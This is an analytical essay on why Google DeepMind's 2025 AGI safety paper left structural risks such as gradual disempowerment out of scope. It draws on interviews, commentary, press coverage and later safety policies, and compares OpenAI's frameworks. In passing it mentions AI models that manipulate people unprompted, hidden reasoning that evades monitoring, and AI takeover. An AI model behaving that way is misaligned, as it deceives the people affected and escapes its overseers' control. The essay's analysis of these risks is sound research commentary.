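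Elsewhere in the interview, Dafoe said that design matters a great deal. He discussed "technological politics", the idea that people pursue political goals through the things they build. Paris's long, straight boulevards, for instance, made it easier for cavalry to put down riots. Wiblin suggested that a social network feature that makes it easy to quote and attack other users may encourage hostility between political groups. Dafoe agreed, and said that recommendation algorithms have profound effects on public debate. A company controls its own recommendation algorithm, so its engineers could reduce a harm to society as a whole by changing a product.

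Dafoe also described "evals in the wild", which look for effects that laboratory tests miss. Researchers study people who already use a model in their work, for example at cybersecurity firms, and measure what difference it makes. The results come late, perhaps months after the model acquired an ability, but they reflect real conditions. He wanted academics, non-profits and governments, as well as companies, to do this research. He applied the method to cybersecurity rather than structural risk, but it could also show whether officials were handing more of their decisions to AI.

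Dafoe's background suggests the same. He co-founded the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. Wiblin introduced him as someone who thinks that cooperative AI may be about as important as aligned AI. The research is about what happens when many parties interact, and much of it is technical.

He had another reason to be cautious about what one company can do. As an academic, he studied why societies sometimes carry on as before despite efforts to change them. Competition is a large part of his answer, because when one group gains an advantage from a technology, its rivals have to adopt it or lose out. He therefore thinks people who want to shape history should focus their efforts where structural pressures won't cancel them out. On this view, a developer that slowed down alone might achieve very little, which is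 a reason to leave competitive pressures to governments even if the eventual remedy has a large technical component.

### Other authors

Anca Dragan used a similar four-part division before the paper came out, in her October 2024 talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. She listed misuse, systemic risks, accidents and misalignment. Her only comment on systemic risks was "I personally find these really hard". She may have meant that they are hard to solve or hard to think about clearly.

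Her remark is similar to Shah's admission in 2021 that he did not understand structural risks well. Together, the two remarks suggest that the paper gives structural risks a single page because some of its senior authors did not feel they had much to say about them. Such a limit on their expertise would fit the scope reading better than the dismissal reading, because people who find a problem confusing are not usually in a position to declare that it has no technical solution.

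Samuel Albanie, another author, discussed the paper for over an hour in July 2025 on AXRP (2025), a podcast about existential risk from AI. About half an hour of the episode covers the plan's assumptions, and most of the rest covers misuse and misalignment. The chapter headings show that structural risk was not a main topic, though it may have come up in passing. The closest chapter, at less than five minutes, covers societal readiness, the part of the misuse plan that depends on partners outside the company.

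According to a summary of *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, a December 2025 episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, Legg also discussed economic disruption and the need for new social structures. His own words would be needed to establish who he thinks should build those structures and how much of the work would be technical.

### Urgent, but a matter for governance

A speaker who calls a problem urgent but leaves it to governments may be either limiting the paper's scope or dismissing the problem. To tell which, a reader would need to know whether the speaker expects technical research to supply a main part of what governments need.

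Shah seems to expect this for at least some collective problems. When a listener asked why he did not prioritise slowing AI down, he replied that the biggest obstacle to a global pause is disagreement about whether AI will take over the world, and that the best way to reduce that disagreement is good scientific evidence. He thinks a takeover is unlikely and expects the evidence to support his view. No developer can bring about a global pause alone, yet Shah gives technical research a central role in deciding whether there should be one.

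He took a similar view of a possible rule about hidden reasoning. Today's language models do most of their long reasoning in text that people can read, and developers rely on this text to monitor them. Wiblin asked whether Google DeepMind could limit how many steps of reasoning a model may take without writing anything down. Shah thought it could, but preferred an industry-wide standard because he thought it would be more stable than one company acting alone. He said that he and his colleagues were about to publish a method, with code, for calculating the number of hidden steps. An industry body would struggle to enforce such a standard without a measurement like this.

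Both of these examples concern misalignment, so they are little evidence of what Shah would do about an economy that no longer served human needs. They do show that he does not treat "a matter for governance" and "a technical problem" as alternatives. Dafoe's sentence about government is compatible with the same attitude, because a "societal-level solution" is one that society as a whole has to adopt, and it can still be technical. Seat belts are an example, since someone had to design them but only a government can require them in every car.

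Shah's comments about his own job give some support to the dismissal reading. He described accelerating governance as something he would do after a career change, not as something his team should start on. If the heads of technical teams all see it that way, the technical part of that work may go undone, even though they would readily agree that it exists.

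## How commentators read the exclusion

Most people who wrote about the 2025 paper listed its four areas of risk and moved on to misalignment, or to the forecast that AGI could arrive by 2030, without asking why the paper leaves out structural risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives the fullest response to the exclusion and mostly approves of it. It is hard to find anyone who explicitly reads the exclusion as a dismissal, even among researchers who might be expected to.

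Commentary is weak evidence of what the authors meant, because commentators had only the same text as everyone else. It is better evidence of how the wording comes across. Mowshowitz also found a problem in the categories themselves.

### Not Google's department

Mowshowitz writes that not every problem in the paper has to be Google's responsibility, and that even where Google is responsible, one document need not cover everything. The first point goes further than the scope reading, which matches the second, because it implies that Google may not need to address some of these problems in any document.

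He gives two reasons for it. Some of the problems, or parts of them, belong to "Future Google and Future Earth", because nobody yet knows an acceptable way to solve them. Google can identify others but is in no position to solve them, since "Google doesn't get to Do Governance".

Neither ground implies that structural risks are not technical problems. A problem that nobody can solve today may still have a technical solution, and Mowshowitz includes a future Google among those who might have to find it. His remark about governance is closer to the dismissal reading, but it is about what a company has the authority to do. The remark is also a little too strong, because although Google cannot pass laws, Dafoe's team at Google DeepMind exists partly to advise on policies and institutions.

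Near the end of his post, Mowshowitz praises Google for saying openly of structural risks, "at least in the context of this document: Not My Department". With the words "in the context of this document", he treats the exclusion as a limit on the scope of one paper.

He accepts the exclusion even though he thinks the excluded risks could be fatal. In a world with many superintelligent agents, he expects that humans would soon have no place making decisions, and then no place at all. He thinks this could not be prevented just by having every AI do what its user asked and respect the spirit of the request. He calls solving alignment necessary but not sufficient, because people would "have to first solve alignment, and then engineer that equilibrium into being", where the equilibrium is a stable arrangement that includes humans and is good for them.

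If alignment has to come first, a company that concentrates on it now is not neglecting the later step. But this defence works only if there is enough time between the two steps. Mowshowitz worries that decisions which look good today could lead society to lose the ability to steer, even before AI takes over. Anyone who shares that worry has a reason to start on structural risk before alignment is finished. He does not say whether "engineer" refers to software, laws or markets, so his use of the word is not evidence that he thinks the problem is technical.

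Mowshowitz praises this division of labour but does not say who should take on structural risk. He does discuss who should do long-term research such as agent foundations, which the paper also leaves out. Ideally, he would give that work to academics, but he thinks they lack the speed, resources and willingness to take risks. Groups funded by safety charities can absorb only so much of it, and he thinks Google would be a great place to do it. If academics and charity-funded groups are similarly limited on structural risk, the division of labour could leave much of that work undone.

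He does complain that the paper covers too little about tragedies of the commons, in which each party does a little damage to something that everyone needs. For example, every copy of every AI system might do a tiny amount of ecological harm, and the total might make the Earth uninhabitable. This fits the paper's definition better than some of its own examples do, since changing one system would barely affect the total.

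Mowshowitz praises Google above all for setting out the whole problem, including the parts it does not plan to address. Developers do this less often than they should. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, gives only Anthropic, OpenAI and Abu Dhabi's G42 more than 10 per cent for explaining why they exclude some kinds of risk. Google DeepMind scored no more than 10 per cent, although it was the only developer to cover all four risk domains that the evaluators suggested. These grades are for safety policies, not for the 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues, and none of the four domains is structural risk. Still, Shah and colleagues were unusually open by industry standards in giving reasons at all.

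### A taxonomy of fault

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that the four areas are "kind of a taxonomy of fault", sorting harms by who is to blame. Misuse is the user's fault, misalignment is the AI's fault for something it did on purpose, and a mistake is the AI's fault for something it did by accident. With structural risks, "Nothing is ever anyone's fault per se". He warns that fault is not an ideal guide to how harms come about, or therefore to how to prevent them.

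Shah and colleagues would describe the areas differently, since they set out to group risks that call for similar remedies. But they sort partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent, which is close to sorting by fault. Grouping by remedy and grouping by fault largely agree when there is an adversary, because defending against an attacker is a distinct kind of work. They differ when nobody means any harm, since there may be nobody at fault but still one party who could easily have prevented the harm.

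Mowshowitz calls his example the Whispering Earring problem, after a short story about a magic earring that gives excellent advice. Someone defers to an AI on one decision after another because its judgement is better, and over the years loses the ability to run their own life. They end up worse off, although no single step was misuse, misalignment or a mistake. He describes this as the gradual disempowerment of a single person. He agrees that the version with many people is structural, but thinks the paper misses the individual case.

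The case is not misuse, because the user never asks the AI to cause harm. It is not a mistake in the paper's sense either, because the harm takes years.

Misalignment fits this case better than Mowshowitz allows. Under the paper's more precise definition, which he quotes, an AI is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI could in principle predict. An assistant that could foresee its user's decline might therefore count as misaligned if its designers would object. It would not count as misaligned if they knew about the decline and accepted it because customers liked the product.

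Whether the harm is structural depends on which of the paper's two definitions one uses. It is not structural under the extended abstract's definition, because a single change would have prevented it. The user could have stopped asking for advice, or the developer could have changed the assistant. It probably is structural under the definition in section 4.4, because nobody intends the harm and it builds up slowly. That section also includes harms to individuals. The objection therefore succeeds against the definition most readers will see, but is much weaker against the longer one. The paper also never claims that its four areas cover everything, as Mowshowitz acknowledges.

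The example is more damaging to the reasons for the exclusion. One of the main reasons was that a developer cannot address structural risks alone, but here a developer could do a good deal. It could train the assistant to ask for the user's own view before giving advice, or study whether long-term users make worse decisions when the assistant is unavailable. If this case counts as structural under section 4.4, the plan excludes a risk to which that reason does not apply. Mowshowitz does not take the argument this far.

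The case gets harder as more people use such assistants. If customers prefer an AI that decides everything for them, a developer that holds back may lose them to a rival. The question of product design then becomes a fully structural problem, because solving it requires some agreement between companies.

One reader of the newsletter replied that the earring would be a good thing, because at least two-thirds of people run their lives badly and an assistant that talked them into better habits would be an "unmitigated good". One comment doesn't show what the public thinks, but this one illustrates the paper's point that people may need a political discussion to settle what counts as a solution.

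Other writers have also had trouble classifying cases like this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, also divides them by who or what is primarily responsible: people, AI systems or the interactions within a complex system. It cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit cleanly into one category. It also observes that harms from people's interaction with AI combine the misalignment of one system with systemic risk.

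Mowshowitz also disagrees with how the paper classifies some of its examples. Losing one's sense of achievement, being distracted from genuine pursuits and losing trust in information seem to him more like mistakes or misuse. He is mostly wrong by the paper's definitions, because these harms develop too slowly to be mistakes and are usually too unintentional to be misuse. But his reaction is understandable, since a lonely person's use of a chatbot does not look much like a problem of interaction between many parties.

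In another passage, he applies the category too broadly. If another AI causes yours to go wrong, he writes, "that's a structural risk", and so not Google's responsibility. Often it would not be a structural risk under the extended abstract's definition. Suppose a seller's AI agent tricks a buyer's agent into overpaying. Making the buyer's agent harder to fool would have prevented the loss, so the definition does not cover it. This sympathetic reading excuses Google from more than the extended abstract does.

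### How the exclusion dropped out of the news

Clark presents the paper in his newsletter as if it had no exclusion. He writes that DeepMind "tackles four main classes of risk" and says the paper gives an overview of each, with "a detailed set of interventions" for dealing with them. His examples are tests for dangerous capabilities and techniques for overseeing and understanding AI that is smarter than people. These are accurate, but they all come from the paper's treatment of misuse and misalignment. Anyone who read only the newsletter would reasonably assume that DeepMind had a plan for structural risks as well.

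Clark spends the rest of his commentary on misalignment. He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its cars might one day decide to run over crowds of people and calling this a long-term research challenge. He finds nothing very surprising in the paper and thinks DeepMind is tackling the problem much as other leading companies are. As a co-founder of one of those companies, he might have regarded a plan limited to misuse and misalignment as normal, or he might not have noticed the limit, but his summary doesn't imply either.

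Axios made a similar change, reporting that Google "offers ways to reduce the risks" in each category, including "societal shifts and policy changes". The paper offers almost no ways to reduce structural risks. It leaves them out partly because they often require new norms or institutions, and the reporter may have read that reason as a recommendation.

Axios also interviewed Shane Legg, a co-author of the paper, who said that AGI "can and should be regulated" and that regulation has to be part of society's response. His comments were about AGI in general. They are consistent with the paper's view that governance matters as much as technical work, but they do not show whether he thinks technical research could help with structural risks.

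Nolan's Fortune report, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, also lists the four areas without mentioning that two are out of scope. It describes structural risks as "conflicting incentives between multiple parties", such as countries or companies. Clark used the same label. The label suits an arms race, but it would not cover the paper's example of a society whose values stop developing because everyone relies on the same AI assistant, which could happen without any conflict of incentives.

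Nolan also writes that DeepMind's strategy for reducing risk focuses on preventing misuse, although the paper spends far more pages on misalignment. She therefore probably left out the limits on structural risk because she was summarizing, not because she had a view about whether such risks are technical.

None of the three critics in the article objects to the exclusion. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called the paper an admirable effort but wanted much more. He warned that superhuman AI threatens "social and political upheaval unmatched in human history". Although that sounds like structural risk, he went on to argue that such systems are unpredictable and that people are much closer to building them than to knowing how to control them. He seems to think the whole plan is inadequate for what is coming.

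Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that AGI is too loosely defined for rigorous scientific evaluation. In earlier writing that Nolan cites, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that AI based on large language models can match human intelligence across all domains. If he is right, the plan may be addressing the wrong technology, but that is irrelevant to how it divides up the risks.

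In response to criticism about definitions, a Google spokesperson said that the approach could work with more than one definition of AGI. The spokesperson added that the company wanted to build safety into its products and gain "international consensus on how best to manage and deploy AI". This is the closest the coverage comes to an official comment on problems that one developer cannot solve alone, but the spokesperson did not mention structural risk.

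The technology press was no more precise. A caption in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind says AGI might outthink humans by 2030* says "The current focus is on the first two" of the four areas. "Current" suggests that the company will address the other two later, whereas the paper promises only unspecified future work. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind outlines safety framework for future AGI development* (2025) calls the paper "comprehensive" and "one of the clearest commitments yet" from the company on AGI safety, though Shah speaks of plans rather than commitments.

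Dragan and colleagues are probably partly to blame, since a reporter working from their announcement would have had no reason to suspect that the paper set aside two of the areas.

### From "out of scope" to "not technical"

A small change in wording can give the exclusion a different meaning. These are the main versions in circulation:

| Who wrote it | Wording | What it suggests about structural risk |
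|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | "out of scope" | The paper has no plan for it. |
| Dragan and colleagues | "a deeper focus on misuse and misalignment" | The paper covers it, but less thoroughly. |
| The Decoder | "The current focus is on the first two" | The company will turn to it later. |
| Axios | "offers ways to reduce the risks" | The paper proposes remedies for it. |
| Clark | "tackles four main classes of risk" | The company is already working on it. |
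| Mowshowitz | "Not My Department" | Somebody else should deal with it, at least as far as this paper is concerned. |

The press accounts all make the plan look more complete than it is, but none presents the exclusion as a claim that structural risks are not technical problems.

That error is easy to make, though. A summary might report the paper as saying that structural risks "require policy, not technical solutions". Each part of this has some basis in the text, but the summary drops "often" from the remark about new norms or institutions, treats both as policy, and overlooks that the paper expresses doubt only about a *single* technical solution. The phrase "out of scope" then seems unnecessary and gets left out, because a risk that needs only policy would be out of scope for any technical paper.

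The result is the strong form of the dismissal reading, and it sounds like a fair summary. A reader would also find it hard to correct without checking the original, because it contains no factual error as obvious as Clark's.

Mowshowitz's heading could lead to the same mistake. Someone who remembers "That's Not My Department" but forgets "at least in the context of this document" might think he accused Google of disowning structural risk altogether.

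### Looking for an explicit dismissal reading

Mowshowitz's post appeared on LessWrong, a forum with many members who work on AI safety, as *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*. The comments there do not discuss structural risk. One commenter doubted whether such documents bind companies at all. The commenter believed the document was written in good faith, but suspected that the company would ignore or amend a safety plan that got in the way of building more capable AI.

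Another commenter replied that official documents can matter even if companies don't follow them, because they make it respectable for governments to take an idea seriously. By that argument, Google DeepMind did some good just by naming gradual disempowerment as a risk. But a government might also accept the company's view of which problems call for technical research, and in that case a vague exclusion is worse than a clear one.

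Someone writing as one of the paper's authors also joined the thread to defend the paper's assumption that AI progress will not come in large jumps. The commenter explained that the plan allows for jumps bigger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and conceded that the authors could be wrong. Nobody asked this person about structural risk, so the other commenters missed an easy chance to settle what the authors meant by excluding it.

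Researchers who study gradual disempowerment have perhaps the clearest reason to object, since the paper names their subject and excludes it, but published objections from them are hard to find. They may have seen the exclusion as an ordinary limit on a technical paper, or preferred to argue for their own subject directly.

The academic paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) makes the more general complaint that researchers concerned with AGI implicitly treat AI safety as if it were only about their own concerns. It argues that this "de-centers" other topics, including misinformation and economic harms, that belong to the field if AI safety means preventing harm from AI. Several of the excluded structural risks overlap with those topics. But the complaint is not aimed at this exclusion, and de-centering a topic is different from asserting that it has no technical solution.

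The same work observes that many projects to prevent harm from AI do not recognisably use engineering methods. If so, a problem could be non-technical and still belong to AI safety. This weakens one worry about the dismissal reading, that calling a risk "not technical" expels it from the field.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, raise a difficulty for any plan built around those two risks. An AI that reliably does what people want is also more useful to someone who wants to seize power. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and that the balance between the two risks depends on social factors. They consider good governance essential, alongside technical measures such as making AI robust and limiting the harm a misaligned system can do.

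Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument gives reason to doubt that a developer can fully account for misuse and misalignment while leaving out social structure. It does not support the claim that technical work cannot address structural problems, and they do not attribute that claim to Google DeepMind.

Later researchers may also cite the 2025 paper for other reasons. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in the introduction to *Distributional AGI Safety*, cite it as an example of work on monitoring AI for dangerous capabilities. All five work at Google DeepMind, and one, Sébastien Krier, also co-wrote the 2025 paper. They criticise the field for designing most of its safety methods around a single powerful AI, when general intelligence might first emerge from many weaker agents working together. This criticism could apply to their colleagues' plan, but they direct it at the field as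 a whole.

Tomašev and colleagues also describe the safety of such a network as "more akin to system governance than single-agent value alignment". The governance they have in mind includes closed software environments for AI agents and market rules for their transactions, and engineers would have to build much of it. The quotation therefore gives the dismissal reading less support from inside the company than it might seem to when quoted alone.

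## What Google DeepMind did after the paper

Google DeepMind does not seem to have published a companion paper on structural risk. Dragan and colleagues called the 2025 paper "a starting point for vital conversations" with the industry, but Shah and colleagues put structural risks outside its scope. In early December 2026, twenty months after the paper came out, there was no sign of a plan for those risks from the company or Shah and colleagues.

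Apart from any sequel to the paper, Google DeepMind did a little on structural risk in its safety policy, its hiring and the research of other teams.

### The safety policy

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's policy for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards. It centers on "critical capability levels", abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions. The company has published two new versions of the framework since the 2025 paper.

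Version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) describe it as covering models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. This is the closest the policy comes to addressing harm to society as a whole.

However, the new level comes under misuse, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines as "threat actors" using a model to cause harm. That definition covers a propagandist who uses the company's Gemini models to swing an election, but not a gradual narrowing of political opinion because millions of people consult the same assistant, which the 2025 paper would call structural.

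The company labelled the manipulation level exploratory and recommended only modest security for it, partly because of the harm's "lower velocity" and partly because society can defend itself. Shah and colleagues had similarly described structural harms as slow enough to leave time to counteract them.

In a post of 26 March, Google DeepMind (2026) reported an experiment on manipulation by AI. Researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI condition or a comparison without AI, and measured their attitudes before and after. They studied the models' propensity to manipulate and how well the manipulation worked. Propensity matters for structural risk because a model that manipulated people unprompted could affect a whole society without a propagandist directing it. But the post presents the research as a way to stop people from misusing AI.

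Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, mentions structural risks by name. Version 3.0 had warned that AI capable of AI research might worsen "other pathways to severe harm", and version 3.1 gives misalignment, misuse and structural risks as examples of those pathways. It sets one level for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and a higher one for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI. It says structural risks "may reach a severe scale" at these levels. This is a small step forward, because the 2025 paper had left open whether its examples of structural risk were severe at all.

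The new version still has no capability level or safeguard specifically for structural risk. Its safeguards for AI research include monitoring a model, restricting what it can do and training it to be aligned. It also recommends strong security, partly because a stolen model could weaken society's ability to adapt to and govern powerful AI. That concern is structural, but the remedy is the usual one, preventing theft.

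Both versions refer readers to the 2025 paper's chapters on misuse and misalignment for examples of safeguards. The paper has no equivalent chapter on structural risk, and whatever the intent behind this omission, it has carried over into the company's policy.

The policy lets Google consider what is already available when judging whether a release is acceptable, which could make a structural problem worse. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has few safeguards, Google's release probably adds little risk. This reasoning is sensible for a single release, but if every developer follows it, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them. Google acknowledges in the policy that its safeguards protect society only if other developers provide similar protection, which no company can ensure by itself.

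*Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) found that version 3.1 was still the latest in late September 2026. The following month, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed the company's new model for misuse and loss of control, and found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Since version 3.1 covers structural risks only where AI speeds up its own development, this suggests that the company had not yet had to address them under its own policy.

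### Economists for a world after AGI

The company also began hiring people to study the kind of society AGI might produce. 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* describes an advertisement for someone to study AGI's influence on economics, law, health and education, among other subjects. Business Today (2026) reported in January that the company was looking for a Chief AGI Economist to set up a research programme. Its subjects included "the distribution of power and resources", which overlaps with gradual disempowerment, one of the risks the 2025 paper excludes.

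Google DeepMind's *Director AGI Economics* (2026), an advertisement dated 7 March, described much the same job under a new title. The post went to Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago. According to Blockchain.News' *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director* (2026), he announced the appointment on 8 May and joined Shane Legg's team. Legg co-wrote the 2025 paper and led the company's AGI Safety Council, so at least one of the paper's authors was close to this work.

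Imas has already described a good example of a structural risk. In an interview reported in *Google DeepMind Economist Warns of an AI ‘Cascade Effect’ on Jobs* (2026), he said he had seen no evidence of mass white-collar job losses from AI. But he worried that firms might lay people off just to avoid looking slow to adopt AI, even if the layoffs left the firms worse off. The risk is structural because no AI system would have to malfunction, and one firm keeping its staff would not stop the others.

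Hiring an economist does little to show which of the two readings is right. If the authors thought structural risks were not technical problems, they would expect social scientists to study them. The appointment is good evidence that the company takes such questions seriously, but that is consistent with both readings.

### Economies of AI agents

Two research papers are more relevant because they propose technical remedies. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, September 2025) considers what might happen if AI agents traded with one another on people's behalf. Agents might crash a market faster than people could react, as automated trading probably did in the "flash crash" of 2010. People with more capable agents might also get better deals, which would increase inequality.

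They suggest partly separating the agents' markets from the human economy, for example by giving agents their own currency. They add that the degree of separation "is not under the control of any single actor", so achieving it would take collective action. This is very close to the 2025 paper's idea of a structural risk. All seven authors are affiliated with Google DeepMind.

In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues made more detailed proposals in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Circuit breakers would slow or halt trading between agents when activity rose suspiciously fast. An agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a fee for making the database worse for everyone else. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful agents might lose business to careless ones. To prevent this, the market could issue safety certificates that let careful agents charge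 more.

They suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions more easily than they can interpret a model's internal reasoning. Laws, insurance and international coordination make up only one of the plan's four layers of defence. The others are market design, the safety of individual agents, and monitoring.

Of everything the company has done, these papers are the best evidence that some of its researchers regard structural risks as partly technical. They are weaker evidence of what the 2025 paper meant by excluding those risks, even though Krier worked on both that paper and *Distributional AGI Safety*. The agent research builds on a 2020 publication by Dafoe and others about cooperation between AI systems, so it would probably have gone ahead even if the 2025 paper had never mentioned structural risk. It also covers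 only some of the excluded risks. A circuit breaker, for example, would not help people who lose their sense of achievement when AI takes over their work.

### Hassabis and the race between developers

The 2025 paper treats races between AI developers as a matter of governance and leaves them out of scope. In September 2026, a senior figure at Google DeepMind took a public position on one such race. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI development. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Amodei wanted independent evaluators to have "employee-like access" to the leading companies, and governments, including authoritarian ones, to coordinate with one another.

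Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis backed the essay the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that "the direction is correct", although the details needed working through. On 30 November, he also endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

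Hassabis could no longer slow the company down himself. On 5 August he had stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) names Koray Kavukcuoglu as the new head of the unit, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

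The company's product launches do not show whether it acted on his view. On 30 September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This limited who could use the model but did not necessarily slow development of the next one. Four weeks later the company launched another flagship, according to Deutscher's *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* (2026).

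A developer that keeps launching models may sincerely want a coordinated slowdown and be waiting for its rivals to agree, or it may have no intention of slowing down. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that refusing would show they wanted regulation that favoured them, or votes in the coming election.

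Amodei responded to the competitive problem by arguing that democracies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If he is right, even an agreement among all the American developers would solve only part of the problem. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but two months later VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and "no real enforcement".

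Hassabis's position shows that a leader of the company thought the race was urgent enough to require government action. It is weak evidence of whether the 2025 paper excluded structural risks only to limit its scope or dismissed them, because someone who thought those risks were purely political would ask governments to act too. He also did not co-write the paper.

### How much the follow-up can show

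An example with invented numbers shows how weak this kind of evidence can be. In it, 100 companies have each published a safety paper with the same exclusion. At 50 of them, the authors only meant to limit the paper's scope, and at the other 50 they believed structural risks were not technical problems. Someone who knows nothing else about a company should start at even odds between the two explanations.

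Suppose 70 per cent of the first group (35 companies) later follow up on structural risk, but only 30 per cent of the second group (15 companies) do. The scope reading is correct for 35 of these 50 companies, so seeing follow-up raises its probability from 50 to 70 per cent.

Now suppose these companies have other teams that would have done the work anyway. Follow-up is still 70 per cent likely in the first group, but now 60 per cent likely in the second, so 35 companies in the first group and 30 in the second follow up. The scope reading is correct for 35 of those 65, or about 54 per cent, barely better than the even odds at the start.

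Google DeepMind is probably closer to the second case. It is a large organisation whose researchers were studying cooperation between AI systems years before the 2025 paper, and it advertised for an economist to build on existing research. Legg and Krier's involvement is some reason to think the paper's authors were more connected to the work than this suggests, but neither is known to have presented it as a response to the exclusion.

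Combining several pieces of weak evidence doesn't help much here. Three independent pieces, each 70 per cent likely on the scope reading and 60 per cent likely on the dismissal reading, would raise the probability of the scope reading from 50 per cent to about 61 per cent. But the new policy, the economist and the research on agents are not independent, because a large company's broad interest in AGI might explain all three, whether the paper was limiting its scope or dismissing structural risk.

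The lack of a companion paper is weak evidence too. Even authors who wanted to write one might not have found the time, and Shah is wary of promising future work in public. If such authors had a 20 per cent chance of publishing one by December 2026, compared with 5 per cent for authors who thought the problem was not technical, its absence would lower the probability of the scope reading only from 50 to about 46 per cent. A published technical plan against gradual disempowerment from Shah's team would have been much stronger evidence for the scope reading, because people who think a problem has no technical solution rarely write one.

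## How other developers' documents handle structural risk

If every leading AI developer leaves structural risk out of its safety plans, Google DeepMind's exclusion may reflect industry habit more than any belief about the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic do leave most of it out, but in different ways and for different reasons.

Most of their documents also differ in purpose from the 2025 paper. The paper is a research plan, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's main safety policies describe when a model needs stronger safeguards. A narrow scope is easier to justify in such a policy because the company has to apply the policy to one model after another.

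### Societal disruption at OpenAI

OpenAI's statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, contains the closest match to the 2025 paper's list of risk areas. OpenAI sorts failures into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. The last covers growing inequality, social tension, shifts in a society's dominant values, and the danger that authoritarian states pull ahead of democracies by making better use of AGI. Most of this would count as structural risk. OpenAI had already named societal disruption alongside misuse and accidents in *Planning for AGI and beyond*.

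OpenAI does not exclude societal disruption, but it proposes few measures specific to it. It says that some disruption may be unavoidable, that societies will have to decide on the trade-offs democratically, and that many solutions will need "complex coordination and shared responsibility". Its main practical measure is to release models step by step so that people have time to adapt. This is an awkward remedy for structural risk, because if the harm comes from widespread reliance on AI, each release may increase that reliance.

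OpenAI also writes that it mitigates each risk according to its impact and "how much we can affect it today". By that rule, a grave risk that one company can barely influence would get little attention. Shah and colleagues reasoned similarly when they called structural risks harder for a developer to address.

*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by Mowshowitz, objects that OpenAI is preparing society for the kind of disruption other technologies cause. He accepts treating AI as a mere tool for now, but calls it "Obvious Nonsense" as a long-term outlook. If he is right, the ways societies adapted to earlier technologies may not be enough.

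OpenAI's *Our principles* goes further, saying that the company expects periods when it will work with governments and other developers to solve serious "societal problems" before it proceeds. In principle, an unsolved structural problem could therefore delay development. To act on this, OpenAI would need a way to tell when a societal problem had become bad enough to justify a delay. It has a policy for making that judgment about other risks.

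### Five tests for a slow harm

That policy is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised on 15 April 2025, thirteen days after Google DeepMind released its paper. Under it, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework.

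Suppose that over twenty years a country's officials hand more and more decisions to AI systems, until voters have hardly any influence. Nobody misuses the AI, and no system deceives anyone.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How the example does |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm | Probably passes, though no single capability is responsible. |
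| Measurable | Tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for harm | Probably fails, because the harm depends on how much officials delegate. |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Unclear. Lost political influence counts only if it leads to one of these. |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve with the tools of 2021 | Probably passes, since older software could not replace most officials' judgement. |
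| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that they cannot put right | Fails the first half but could pass the second. |

A slow harm can still meet OpenAI's fifth criterion if nobody can repair it. This is an improvement on the 2025 paper, which defines structural risks partly by how much time people have to counteract them. If a harm ends in lock-in, whether people can still repair it matters more than how much time they had. However, people may not realize that a slow harm is becoming irreparable until they can no longer repair it.

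The severity criterion fits structural risk badly. In Shah's 2021 scenario, the economy stops serving human needs, yet economic measures might show no damage.

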